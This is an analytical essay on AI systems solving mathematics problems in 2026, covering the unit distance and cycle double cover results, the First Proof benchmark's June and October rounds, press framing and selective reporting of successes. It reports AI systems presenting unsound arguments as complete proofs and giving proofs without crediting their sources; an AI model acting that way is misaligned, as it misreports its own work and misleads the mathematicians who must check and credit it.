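The model gave no value for δ, and the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10<sup>-38</sup>. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 0.014 on the day of the announcement. According to ScienceAlert, even Sawin's version starts to beat the grid only at around 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> dots, so you could not see the improvement on paper. The true exponent is still unknown but lies between 1.014 and 4/3.

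### What the model did and what people did

OpenAI (2026) says the solver was a new general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped with software for searching through proof strategies. The model was not available to the public. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Sawhney also wrote the prompt for OpenAI's entry in First Proof.

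The model generated the mathematics "in one shot". Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, calls this the first famous open problem that AI solved with no human intervention after someone gave it the problem. But people chose what to try, confirmed that the answer was right and helped to write it up, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, which still runs to more than 75,000 words, as 南 (2026) reported in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*.

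Bloom thinks nobody had found the counterexample because a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with exotic number systems and know the relevant number theory, and few people would meet all four conditions. Will Sawin adds that the natural first experiment is discouraging, because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single number system gives essentially the same bound. The bound improves only with an infinite sequence of larger and larger systems.

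Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Her claim is hard to test. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size, but didn't find one. He also thought of using larger systems, but they seemed "very scary". Wood still has a good point, because no such team would have formed without a reason to doubt Erdős. Either way, the AI's advantage came partly from working on something that experts considered a poor use of their time.

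### Two more conjectures in July

On Friday 10 July, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, together with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that any network of dots joined by lines has a set of loops that uses each line exactly twice, as long as the network has no bridge (a line whose removal would cut off one part from another).

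OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* takes less than three pages. Considering networks in which three lines meet at every dot is enough. A theorem from the mid-1970s lets you label each line with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the three labels at any dot add to 000 without carrying. The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings, chosen so that each string appears either twice or not at all at any dot. The lines that carry a given string then form closed loops. Since each line carries two strings, it lies on exactly two loops. Showing that the replacement is always possible takes about a page of linear algebra.

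Howlett (2026) covered the proof for Scientific American on 14 July in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reported that the proof took just under an hour. It also reported that Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, the same complaint First Proof's referees had made in June.

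Later that month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. Mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning, and Alpöge's post had more than 20 million views when Fortune (2026) covered it on 21 July. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune that it was "a big day". The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* repeated Fortune's description of the counterexample as the latest in a series of breakthroughs.

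### The same outlets on success and failure

| Outlet | On AI solving an open problem | On First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge — researchers are astonished | Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test |
| Scientific American | OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet | AI scores a "C–" on its hardest math test yet |
| Scientific American (Howlett) | ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture | The same article |
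| ScienceNet and China Science Daily, which share a publisher | OpenAI model overturns an 80-year-old classic conjecture, shaking the academic world | Results of the strictest maths test are out: AI is not as good as humans |

Editors presented AI's solutions to open problems mainly as progress for AI, and none of the headlines about them says that AI beat humans. They presented only First Proof's mixed result as a contest, although that comparison would have had more basis on the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Scientific American's article does begin with "80 years of fruitless struggle by human mathematicians", and Howlett's July subheading mentions problems that had "left humans stumped".

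The articles differ less than their headlines, which went from a C– for AI to a historic proof in five weeks. Scientific American's May report opened enthusiastically but warned that groundbreaking new ideas were still beyond language models. It also quoted Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who guessed that the AI "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had missed something. Howlett's June article described AI as a useful but deeply flawed assistant, and the July article was similar in tone. Howlett wrote that the cycle double cover proof needed "surprisingly little in the way of new ideas" and suspected that AI companies were finding easy problems that had only looked hard.

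Castelvecchi's two Nature articles make a similar pair. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a feature dated 21 May, described how Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that Erdős had posed in 1966. The feature also included warnings about convincing but wrong proofs and reported that researchers were eagerly awaiting First Proof's June test. It compared AI with what AI could do a year earlier, while Castelvecchi's article three weeks later compared it with mathematicians who had solved every problem. Both comparisons are reasonable to report, but the first was bound to make AI look good and the second to make it look bad.

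In Science News, Hulick (2026) treated the Erdős result as correct but concentrated on what it meant for checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open. The article, *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, appeared on 8 June, two days before First Proof reported trouble with checking proofs and crediting ideas.

### Successes without a count of failures

OpenAI found its unit distance proof while testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve. The First Proof organisers fixed their ten problems in advance and published every failure.

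If a system has probability *p* of solving each problem on a list of *N*, and the problems are independent, it will solve at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose *p* is 1%. On a list of 300 problems, the system has a 95% chance of solving at least one, which its makers can then announce. On a test of ten such problems, it has a 90% chance of solving none. The press could therefore report the same system as a breakthrough in one case and a failure in the other.

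Real figures of this kind are rare, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides an example. Researchers ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős problems in an open-source collection of conjectures written for a computer to check. The agent resolved nine, about 2.5%. Its makers could fairly announce that AI had solved nine Erdős problems, while a newspaper applying the standard Blitz quotidiano used for the First Proof systems could report that the agent had failed to solve 344.

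The number of attempts at each problem matters too. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports this number for a system called h1, which tried each of six Erdős problems 16 times. On one problem, all 16 attempts ran out of time, and the paper counts them as failures. OpenAI returned to the unit distance problem after checking the proof, and measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computation. Those measurements help show whether the original success was a fluke, but they give no information about the other problems in the collection.

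The mathematicians who examined the proof were aware of this. Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists", while people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Wood warned that the result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed" a proof and been wrong. Johnson wrote in the Washington Post that companies publicize their successes while mathematicians who use the tools find them uneven. When OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August, Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had paid to try.

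Selection does not make the unit distance proof any less correct or impressive. It would be a major result even if the model had failed on a thousand other problems, just as nobody judges mathematicians by their success rate. The "perfect 10" for humans in June also consisted of selected successes.

*From Solvers to Research* rightly concludes from such cases that benchmark scores and solutions to open problems are different achievements and do not form "successive levels on a single capability scale".

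### Did the breakthroughs have better models or more help?

Besides selection, another possible explanation is that the systems behind the breakthroughs had advantages that the June entrants lacked. The table compares the two OpenAI results with ProofCouncil's run.

| | Unit distance, May | Cycle double cover, July | ProofCouncil in First Proof, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, announced with the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Models public by 28 May |
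| Computation | Hundreds of pages of reasoning | Up to 64 agents at once, for just under an hour | 22.9 hours and $3,186 for ten problems |
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI, as part of a collection | OpenAI | First Proof |
| Hint about the answer | Asked whether Erdős was right | Told to assume that a proof exists | Some problems stated the true result |

Only the unit distance result is documented as coming from an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol was new in July, six weeks after First Proof's cut-off, so it may have been better than the models in the June test. Claude Fable 5 also became public too late for that test. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price used an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, so even the models available to the public in April could solve some open problems.

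Evidence also suggests that an older public model could have come close to solving the unit distance problem. After OpenAI's announcement, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tested a harness running on Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem, with no internet access. Over 15 rounds, the harness produced a 22-page draft that reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. By then it was already known that the problem was worth trying, which OpenAI had not known in May. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main model in Princeton's Momus, which passed only one of the ten First Proof problems. A low score in June therefore did not prove that the underlying model was incapable of work at this level, especially since technical faults had damaged Momus's run.

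The clearest record of human help is OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, which fills about a page and a half and reads like instructions to the manager of a research group. OpenAI told the model to start its agents on different approaches, keep most of them from learning which approach was the current favourite, and use some agents to look for flaws in every candidate proof. The model was not allowed to look for a solution online, and it had to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up.

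The prompt contains no mathematical idea for the proof, but the instruction to assume that a proof exists is a substantial hint. It kept the model from spending time searching for counterexamples, and the prompters could not have known that a proof existed. ChatGPT's entry in First Proof had only a short general prompt and no team of agents. ProofCouncil's critic and council did some of the same work, so the July method was already feasible in June.

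Little is on record about how the Jacobian counterexample was found, beyond the fact that an employee of the company that makes Claude Fable 5 used the model. That is not enough to tell how much of the result came from the model's ability and how much from the effort and judgement of the people around it.

### Are old puzzles easier than new problems?

Among the June retellings, only Gulf News tried to reconcile the First Proof results with AI's success on old open problems. It called success on an old puzzle "a very different thing" from answering a new research question. The two tasks do differ, but the article implies that AI is good at old problems and bad at new ones, and the evidence suggests the opposite.

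The four systems in First Proof solved seven of ten new problems. The agent that tried 353 Erdős problems solved nine. These were different systems under different rules, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but AI clearly fails on most old problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* even suggests that problems may not be hard enough for current systems if their contributors have already solved them with short, unpublished proofs. A problem that experts have failed to solve for decades will usually be harder than one that its authors solved in a few weeks.

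First Proof's problems were not entirely new either. Problem 6 came out of work on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, and Problem 2 was a variation on a 1977 question about Möbius bands. AI gave passing answers to both.

A model's training data could include an old open problem and many failed attempts at it, which is perhaps what Gulf News meant. But it cannot include the solution, because nobody has written one. In this respect an open problem is an even safer test than First Proof, where two of the February problems turned out to have solutions or sketches online.

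Whether AI can solve an open problem depends more on how close the problem is to existing literature than on its age. The cycle double cover proof combines a theorem from the 1970s with elementary algebra. The unit distance proof also uses known tools, though they came from a distant field. In First Proof, AI adapted Schwartz's published argument on Problem 2. Lauren Williams thought the three unsolved problems tended to be further from published work.

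But "close to the literature" can mean two things. Problem 2 had a published proof to follow. For the unit distance problem, the ingredients were in print, but nobody had combined them, and mathematicians had reasons to think the combination would fail. Arul Shankar, one of the nine commentators, considers the result original and ingenious. If such a proof counts as close to the literature, so does a good deal of human mathematics. Closeness to the literature also doesn't explain every failure, because on Problem 10 ProofCouncil had the right approach but failed to carry it out.

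Gowers suggests measuring difficulty more precisely, by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is "look for a counterexample". Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related Erdős problem. A problem with a short list of hints can still stay open for 80 years if everyone is convinced that the first hint is wrong.

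That may be why Gowers was relieved to learn that the AI had disproved the conjecture. He had misheard at first and spent an evening believing that the AI had proved Erdős right, which would probably have required a major new idea. The Jacobian result was also a counterexample, and so was the answer to Problem 7, the only First Proof problem that all four systems solved. But the cycle double cover result is a proof, so not all of AI's successes were counterexamples.

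The branch of mathematics probably also matters. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better in some areas than in others, and knew of nothing interesting it had done in category theory, a very abstract field. Many of Erdős's problems are short questions about numbers, points or networks, and a company can give a model hundreds of them. First Proof deliberately drew its ten problems from different fields, and the three that no system solved came from metric geometry, tropical geometry and von Neumann algebras.

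## How did mathematicians read the results?

The mathematicians who commented in June mostly talked about what AI could do for them, what it would cost and how to check its work. Lauren Williams and Mohammed Abouzaid spoke to reporters as organisers, Johannes Schmitt as leader of the winning team, and Jeremy Avigad and Kevin Barreto as observers. None of them said in published remarks that people had won. Several mathematicians thought people were still better at important parts of mathematics, but mostly at parts the test had left out.

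### Why three problems went unsolved

Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature, "either in subject matter or proof ideas". Abouzaid and colleagues also observe that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and give Problem 2 as the example.

This explanation only partly fits what the problems' authors wrote before the test. The proof for Problem 10 adapts an argument about groups that one of its authors had published in 2024, so the systems had a model to follow, but all four failed. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy wrote that there was little literature on the conjecture behind Problem 6 and that their argument was very different from the one in the closest paper, but two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Sucharit Sarkar thought the object in Problem 7 was completely new, but every system passed. Williams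 was describing a tendency, and ten problems are too few to establish much more.

Schmitt's distinction between missing ideas and unfinished details fits Problem 10 better. It matters for improving the systems, because more time might fix the details without producing the idea. Even with details, more time does not always help. In practice runs, Schmitt and colleagues found that ProofCouncil often kept patching one fault in a proof without getting closer to a solution. They suggest running several attempts in parallel, which would cost a lot more.

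Terence Tao, who was on the UCLA team, compared people and AI more directly. He told Johnson that the models kept improving, but he contrasted climbing with jumping and likened human experts to mountaineers who "patiently scout out the terrain". This comparison favours people for how they work, not for how many problems they solved. ProofCouncil's notes on failed attempts and repeated revisions are meant to make a model work more like a climber.

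### Correct proofs without credit

Williams was surprised by how few sources the AI systems cited, and told Howlett, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." Martin Hairer, who had helped write the February problems, told Johnson that of course everybody was impressed, but that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way". He also found that it took a lot of effort to convince himself an AI proof was right.

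Kolda had run into missing citations in February, when two AI systems solved the problem Kolda had contributed. Both used a published technique that was not in Kolda's own solution, without naming the source. Kolda suspected that a source existed only because the two answers were so similar, and then had to find it.

This is a serious complaint, but those making it accept that the proofs were correct, so it is a poor argument that AI lost to people at solving the problems. It does make the passes harder to interpret, because a reader who doesn't know the sources can't tell how much of a proof is new.

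### Who can pay, and who will read it all?

Abouzaid was more concerned with the cost. Abouzaid told Howlett that the software around a model works by "making the AI persist", which costs money, and called this "an economic question—about research funding and research productivity".

If persistence reliably produces proofs, mathematicians with large budgets will have an advantage over those without. The June evidence for this is mixed, because extra spending helped ProofCouncil but not UCLA. Abouzaid feared a competition between well-funded and poorly funded mathematicians, which "humans won" does not describe. The organisers repeated this concern when First Proof announced its October results.

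Proofs also take time to read. In a post looking back on the February round, Tao described mathematics as moving "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". People and software had produced more plausible solutions than anyone could readily check or absorb. Even the 39 answers in June kept thirty referees busy for two days.

A correct proof may also be of little use to others. Mathematicians who read ProofCouncil's work told Schmitt's team that the proofs were dense and non-experts would need a longer version. By August, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao was arguing that a result also needs an account of how someone reached it to get into textbooks.

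### Is proving theorems the same as doing mathematics?

Before giving any results in the June report, the organisers argue that proof is only one stage of mathematics. They quote Henri Poincaré's remark, "It is by logic that we prove, but by intuition that we discover," and compare proving to making an artwork after someone has had the idea for it.

Williams told Johnson that somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking, though people imagine that mathematicians pull a conjecture out of a box and try to prove it. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, Williams said, but it probably wouldn't be an interesting question.

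Kolda, an applied mathematician, had argued in February that judgement would remain the mathematician's main role even if AI stopped inventing citations. Much of Kolda's work is turning other people's vague practical problems into precise mathematical ones. Human collaborators will argue about whether a problem is the right one, but an AI system has "no opinion on whether or not the question makes sense".

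Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI partly agreed. Bubeck told Johnson that AI was better at proofs that require keeping track of many things at once, but weaker at understanding why it was doing something, because mathematicians usually solve a problem as part of a broader programme and the models "don't have broader agendas". The remark is more credible because Bubeck was admitting a limitation of OpenAI's product, although OpenAI also has a reason to reassure mathematicians that it won't make them redundant.

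Problem 7 illustrates the organisers' point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the space, and that its properties were fairly easy to work out once you understood it. The problem statement gave the AI systems this definition, so the most creative part of the work was already done when all four answered the question correctly.

Not every problem divides so neatly. On Problem 9, three systems had to invent a description before they could prove it correct. The importance of proof also varies between fields. Gilbert, who helped create the second batch, recalls a statistician at the problem-writing workshop suggesting that stating the problem matters more in younger fields. Older areas of mathematics have had lists of open problems for decades or centuries, so a system that could only prove things would still be very valuable there.

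The argument does show that a perfect score on First Proof would not have meant AI could do everything a mathematician does. The organisers had also limited the February test to proofs, so they did not invent the distinction to explain away a good score in June.

The evidence about the stages that First Proof did not test was only anecdotal. Nikhil Srivastava told Moskowitz about a colleague who got one really good question out of a hundred from AI. That sounds low, but Srivastava gave no figure for people. Gilbert describes a junior mathematician at the workshop who uploaded several recent papers and asked AI models for follow-up questions. To everyone's surprise, they produced one whose answer would make a paper. The mathematician was "stunned, excited, and demoralized all at the same time".

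### Mathematicians as users

Mathematicians also judged ProofCouncil's work on their own open problems. Schmitt's team sent the answers back to the people, mostly researchers at ETH Zurich, who had supplied the 30 problems for tuning the system. The team had received 21 reviews when it published the results in July.

| The researchers' judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, but not fully checked | 2 |
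| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem than the one intended | 2 |

ProofCouncil completely solved about a quarter of the problems in this table, compared with 60% in First Proof. The lower rate is unsurprising, because nobody knew in advance that these problems had short solutions. The partial answers were often useful, and some researchers said that an answer had narrowed down what they should try next. One researcher received a complete solution that used an unexpected approach and went well beyond what they had hoped for from the project.

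No reviewer found a false proof among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem. This is a better record than ProofCouncil had in June, when its critic accepted a flawed proof of Problem 8. But the evidence is weaker than First Proof's. The team adjusted the system between runs, one of the problems came from a team member, and the solutions are private, so outsiders can't check them. The system gave no answer to three other problems because of technical faults.

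The team also tried three public problems of Paul Erdős and made progress on one. In that problem, you start with *n* different whole numbers and divide each by the largest factor it shares with each number in the set, including itself. The goal is to find the smallest possible number of different results. The published lower and upper bounds were roughly *n*<sup>1/2</sup> and *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, and ProofCouncil found a construction that lowers the upper exponent to essentially 1/2.

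Schmitt and colleagues report that Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had already announced that 2/3 was not the right exponent. Leader mentioned it in the abstract of a 2009 talk. The team knows of no written proof, but it does not claim to have been first. Williams found this sort of credit missing from the AI systems' answers in June.

### What the observers wanted to know

Avigad's praise for the tighter controls was about the experiment, not the AI systems. Barreto wanted internal models included in the test "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

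Williams instead wanted to know what mathematicians could get from public models. The June test answered that question, but headline writers treated the result as an answer to Barreto's when they wrote about what "AI" could or couldn't do.

Most of the people whom reporters quoted had some stake in the test or in AI:

| Mathematician | Connection |
|---|---|
| Williams, Abouzaid, Srivastava | Unpaid editors of First Proof, which took donations from OpenAI and Anthropic |
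| Hairer, Kolda | Helped write the February problems |
| Schmitt | Led the ProofCouncil team, which had support from a Google gift to ETH Zurich and free credits for Google's Gemini |
| Tao | Member of the UCLA team |
| Bubeck | OpenAI employee and contact for its entry |
| Avigad | Heads the institute that hosted First Proof's online forum |
| Gilbert | Wrote a candidate problem; says that no AI company provides funding |
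| Barreto | Runs informal AI benchmarks |

The organisers had taken money from AI companies but criticised the citations and cost of those companies' products. Schmitt's team had a reason to promote ProofCouncil, yet its paper describes the system's failures in detail. The Princeton team had a reason to blame its low score on technical faults, but First Proof published the logs, so others can check for those faults.

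### A contest with the companies

Gilbert's account comes closest to describing a contest. It records what some of the people behind the problems thought was at stake. It is not a reaction to the results, because Gilbert wrote it during the workshop and published it on 10 June, just before the organisers announced them.

Gilbert writes that there was "quite a bit of 'us vs them'" among the mathematicians, but "them" meant the AI companies. The mathematicians advised one another not to join the companies or try their own questions on existing software. They also worried that a well-known name on a problem would bring the companies more glory. According to Gilbert, OpenAI wanted to "win" First Proof and was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027. Gilbert describes some of the information about the companies as gossip, but the mathematicians' suspicion was real. Gilbert compares the situation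 to drug companies sponsoring research or even designing the trials, with potentially "trillions of dollars riding on bragging rights".

The group also discussed whether to pay people for writing problems. Mathematicians usually treat problems as belonging to the community, but these would be valuable data for a company. The group then talked about what AI would mean for graduate students and young faculty. The junior mathematician was the most openly frightened, and the others assured him that he would get tenure.

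Johnson wrote that First Proof began as an attempt to regain control of the narrative from technology companies. The organisers' stated goal was to give mathematicians and the public accurate information, and Srivastava said at a webinar before the announcement, "I didn't know what the outcome would be". Exaggerating a human victory would serve that goal no better than exaggerating an AI one, so the "humans won" headline on Husain's Gulf News article was not necessarily a success for the project, even if Johnson's account is right.

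The mathematics blog Aperiodical summarised the results much as the headlines did, writing that humans had solved all the problems. Others had drawn the opposite lesson from the February round. Daniel Litt analysed those earlier results in a blog post, quoted by Quanta Magazine, and concluded that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer".

In February, Michael Harris, the mathematician whose blog published Kolda's guest post, had objected to headlines that were too favourable to AI. He noticed that some articles had a second title, which appeared in search results or above the text. One for the New York Times article on First Proof was "These Mathematicians Are Trying to Educate A.I.", while the published headline was about putting it to the test. Harris blamed an "incorrigible editor" who had missed the point of the project. "Humans won" was also a second title, but it exaggerated in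 favour of people.

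## Did the June verdict last?

The June verdict on what AI could do lasted about four months. On 14 October 2026 First Proof published the results of its third batch of ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. The June complaints about citations, writing and cost have held up better than the June scores.

### The summer experiment

First Proof had held back a few problems in June for the public to try. Abouzaid and colleagues planned to release two on 17 June, publish the solutions a week later and add several more over the following weeks. The organisers let people use any AI system and asked them for a full transcript of their exchanges with it and a record of the tokens or money spent, which would have helped with February's arguments about human help. But First Proof did not plan to verify that the systems had worked alone or that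 the answers were right, so the experiment has no official score to compare with June's.

### New attempts on the three unsolved problems

In September a group at UCLA, including several members of the June team, ran a new harness called Ansatz on the ten June problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that it fully solved nine of them, including Problems 4, 8 and 10, which none of the four systems had solved in June.

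Ansatz runs ten AI "workers" in parallel, in this case copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with no web access. They store intermediate results in a shared memory, and a separate copy of the model has to approve each result before the workers can build on it. Problems 8 and 10 took less than 45 minutes each. Problem 4 took about eight hours over two sessions, and between sessions the people running Ansatz stepped in to force a rethink of the strategy.

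"Solved" here means that the harness's own verifier accepted the proof, and no expert refereed it. This is a weakness, because in June a fresh critic in ProofCouncil accepted a flawed proof of Problem 8. Jiang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers can disagree. After they let the workers approve their own results, a fresh verifier rejected 20 of the 206 it checked. The human solutions had also been online for a month when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so it's hard to rule out that the model had seen them.

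Still, the pattern of successes is plausible. The team also tried four cut-down versions of the harness with five workers each. All four solved Problem 8, two solved Problem 10 and none solved Problem 4. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang had thought a graduate student could do Problem 8, while Problem 4 seemed to need an unusual idea. There is also some evidence from human graders. Zhao and colleagues' system passed eight of the ten June problems, according to experts they chose, so it must have passed at least one of these three.

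Ansatz worked on Problem 3 for about 29 hours and accumulated 4,102 accepted facts, but it didn't reach a complete answer. Milojević and Sudakov didn't have one either.

### The October test

First Proof ran the third batch between 2 and 5 October under much the same rules as in June, but raised the page limit for human proofs from eight to 12. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the answers.

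The grading was different, with referees giving separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A blank answer scored zero, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a proof that was likely to be wrong.

The models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) and the scores from Jiang and colleagues.

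| System | Developer | Models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Team led by Tim Gehrunger | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Team led by Yuanjie Ren | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3 | 0 |

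Only ProofCouncil solved the problems on flow entropy and Tyurin mirrors. The one problem it missed, on geodesic boundaries, was solved by GPT-6 Astra, the model it runs on, without a harness. MerLean also used Astra and solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. In June, UCLA's harness had added nothing to its main model's score, so by October two of the four harnesses built on OpenAI's best public model had failed to improve on it.

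Both leading systems cost less to run in October than in June. By First Proof's figures, the cost of ProofCouncil's run fell from $3,186 to $1,888, and that of OpenAI's single model, which got seven out of ten, fell from $117 to $36. But ProofCouncil now cost 52 times as much as OpenAI's model, up from 27 times. If the two sets of problems were about equally hard, a mathematician could get a higher score for $36 in October than anyone had got for $3,186 in June.

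Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. The score is low, but leaving a problem blank is more useful than presenting an unsound argument as a complete proof, as ChatGPT did several times in June. One system's results are not much evidence that the negative marks led to the blanks. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was a donor to First Proof, so both companies were now donors with systems in the test, as only OpenAI had been in June.

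Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Its run cost about $2,000, and every answer contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open models are much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI, a research group, measured a gap of about four months in May. This may be right, but the evidence is one model in one harness, and MerLean's result suggests that a harness can make a good model perform worse.

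The old faults remained, though citation had improved substantially. The best system in the test could prove nearly everything it was asked to but often wrote its proofs up badly. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

### Can the two scores be compared?

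The June and October results can be compared only roughly. The October problems were new, their proofs could be longer, and nobody has measured whether they were harder or easier than June's. Passing in October depended on an average of referees' scores instead of an editor's decision. The negative marks also favored systems that left out weak answers, although this shouldn't raise the number they got right.

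By the official June decisions, ProofCouncil rose from six passes in June to nine in October, and OpenAI's model rose from five to seven. Even ProofCouncil's gain could be partly luck. If its 15 passes had fallen at random among the 20 problems in the two rounds, nine or more would have fallen in October about 15% of the time. For OpenAI's model, the chance of seven or more of its 12 passes falling in October is about a third.

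The scores alone are therefore weak evidence of progress. But OpenAI's model improved at a third of the price, and newer models apparently did better on the June problems themselves. An easier set of questions in October probably doesn't explain all of this.

### What the press made of it

Press coverage of the October results is hard to find. SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site, published a report the next day with a headline that translates as "Congratulations, AI has almost caught up with mathematicians. Get your wallets ready, the free intelligence is over".

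The article still compared AI with people, but now described AI as close behind instead of beaten. The comparison had no better basis than in June, because mathematicians hadn't taken this test either. The rest of the article is about money, and it reports the scores, the costs and the citation problems accurately. It links to First Proof's press release, but the comparison with people didn't come from there, because the release compares AI systems only with one another.

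It is unclear whether Scientific American, Nature, Gulf News or WION returned to the story. Few follow-up reports are easy to find, but that does not mean these outlets ignored it.

### Meanwhile, the open problems

The third batch came amid bigger news. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) describes a summer of turmoil that culminated on 8 September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Even these critics did not argue that people were comfortably ahead at solving problems.

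OpenAI also published a large collection of results on 6 October, the day after First Proof finished testing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the collection covers 372 open problems, of which OpenAI counts 63% as fully solved. This time the company said how many problems it had tried, about 4,000, so the model fully solved around 6% of them. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

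An unreleased internal model produced these results, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. First Proof's rules would have excluded that model. So the gap between the best AI and the AI in the test, which Kevin Barreto had wanted to measure in June, still existed in October.

Public models were much weaker on open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five AIs 68 problems of Paul Erdős that were still open in August, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The same model solved 70% of First Proof's October problems for less than $4 each. The Erdős test also required proofs in Lean, which may explain part of the difference, but most of it is probably because somebody had already solved the First Proof problems. A newspaper could have used either figure to describe AI's ability in "research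 mathematics".

### Which June claims held up?

The broadest claim, Nature's statement that the models did not live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, has dated the most. The best evidence for it was that specialists had solved three problems on which every system failed. In October, each problem was solved by at least one system. Each system still missed at least one problem, so a headline could have read "humans 10, AI 9", but only because the human score was fixed at ten before the test began.

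The headline on Husain's article, "humans won", was wrong in June for the same reason and looked stranger by October. The article predicted that AI might "eventually" tackle problems autonomously, and "in narrow domains". That is harder to defend after a round in which systems worked alone on problems ranging from geometry to statistics.

Scientific American's C– would now be an A– for ProofCouncil, and GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten would be a C–. Howlett's description of AI as useful but deeply flawed has held up better than the grade above it. "Useful" is now too weak, but "flawed" still describes the citations and the writing, as well as some entrants' mathematics.

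The organisers' June concerns mostly still applied in October. Checking the answers again took thirty experts two days, and the best score was still expensive to achieve, though less so than in June. First Proof still tested proofs of statements that people had formulated, so the October results provided no new evidence for or against Nikhil Srivastava's view that AI was poor at asking questions.

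First Proof's method also remained useful after the scores were out of date. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an August essay that appears to be the text of a lecture by Terence Tao, singles out First Proof's results as evidence of what AI can do. Tao had been on one of the June teams, so he is not a disinterested judge, but the reason for the choice is sound. With most AI mathematics, according to the lecture as quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, "successes are announced and failures are not." First Proof publishes both, and plans to do so again in January 2027, when it will test open-weight and closed systems separately.
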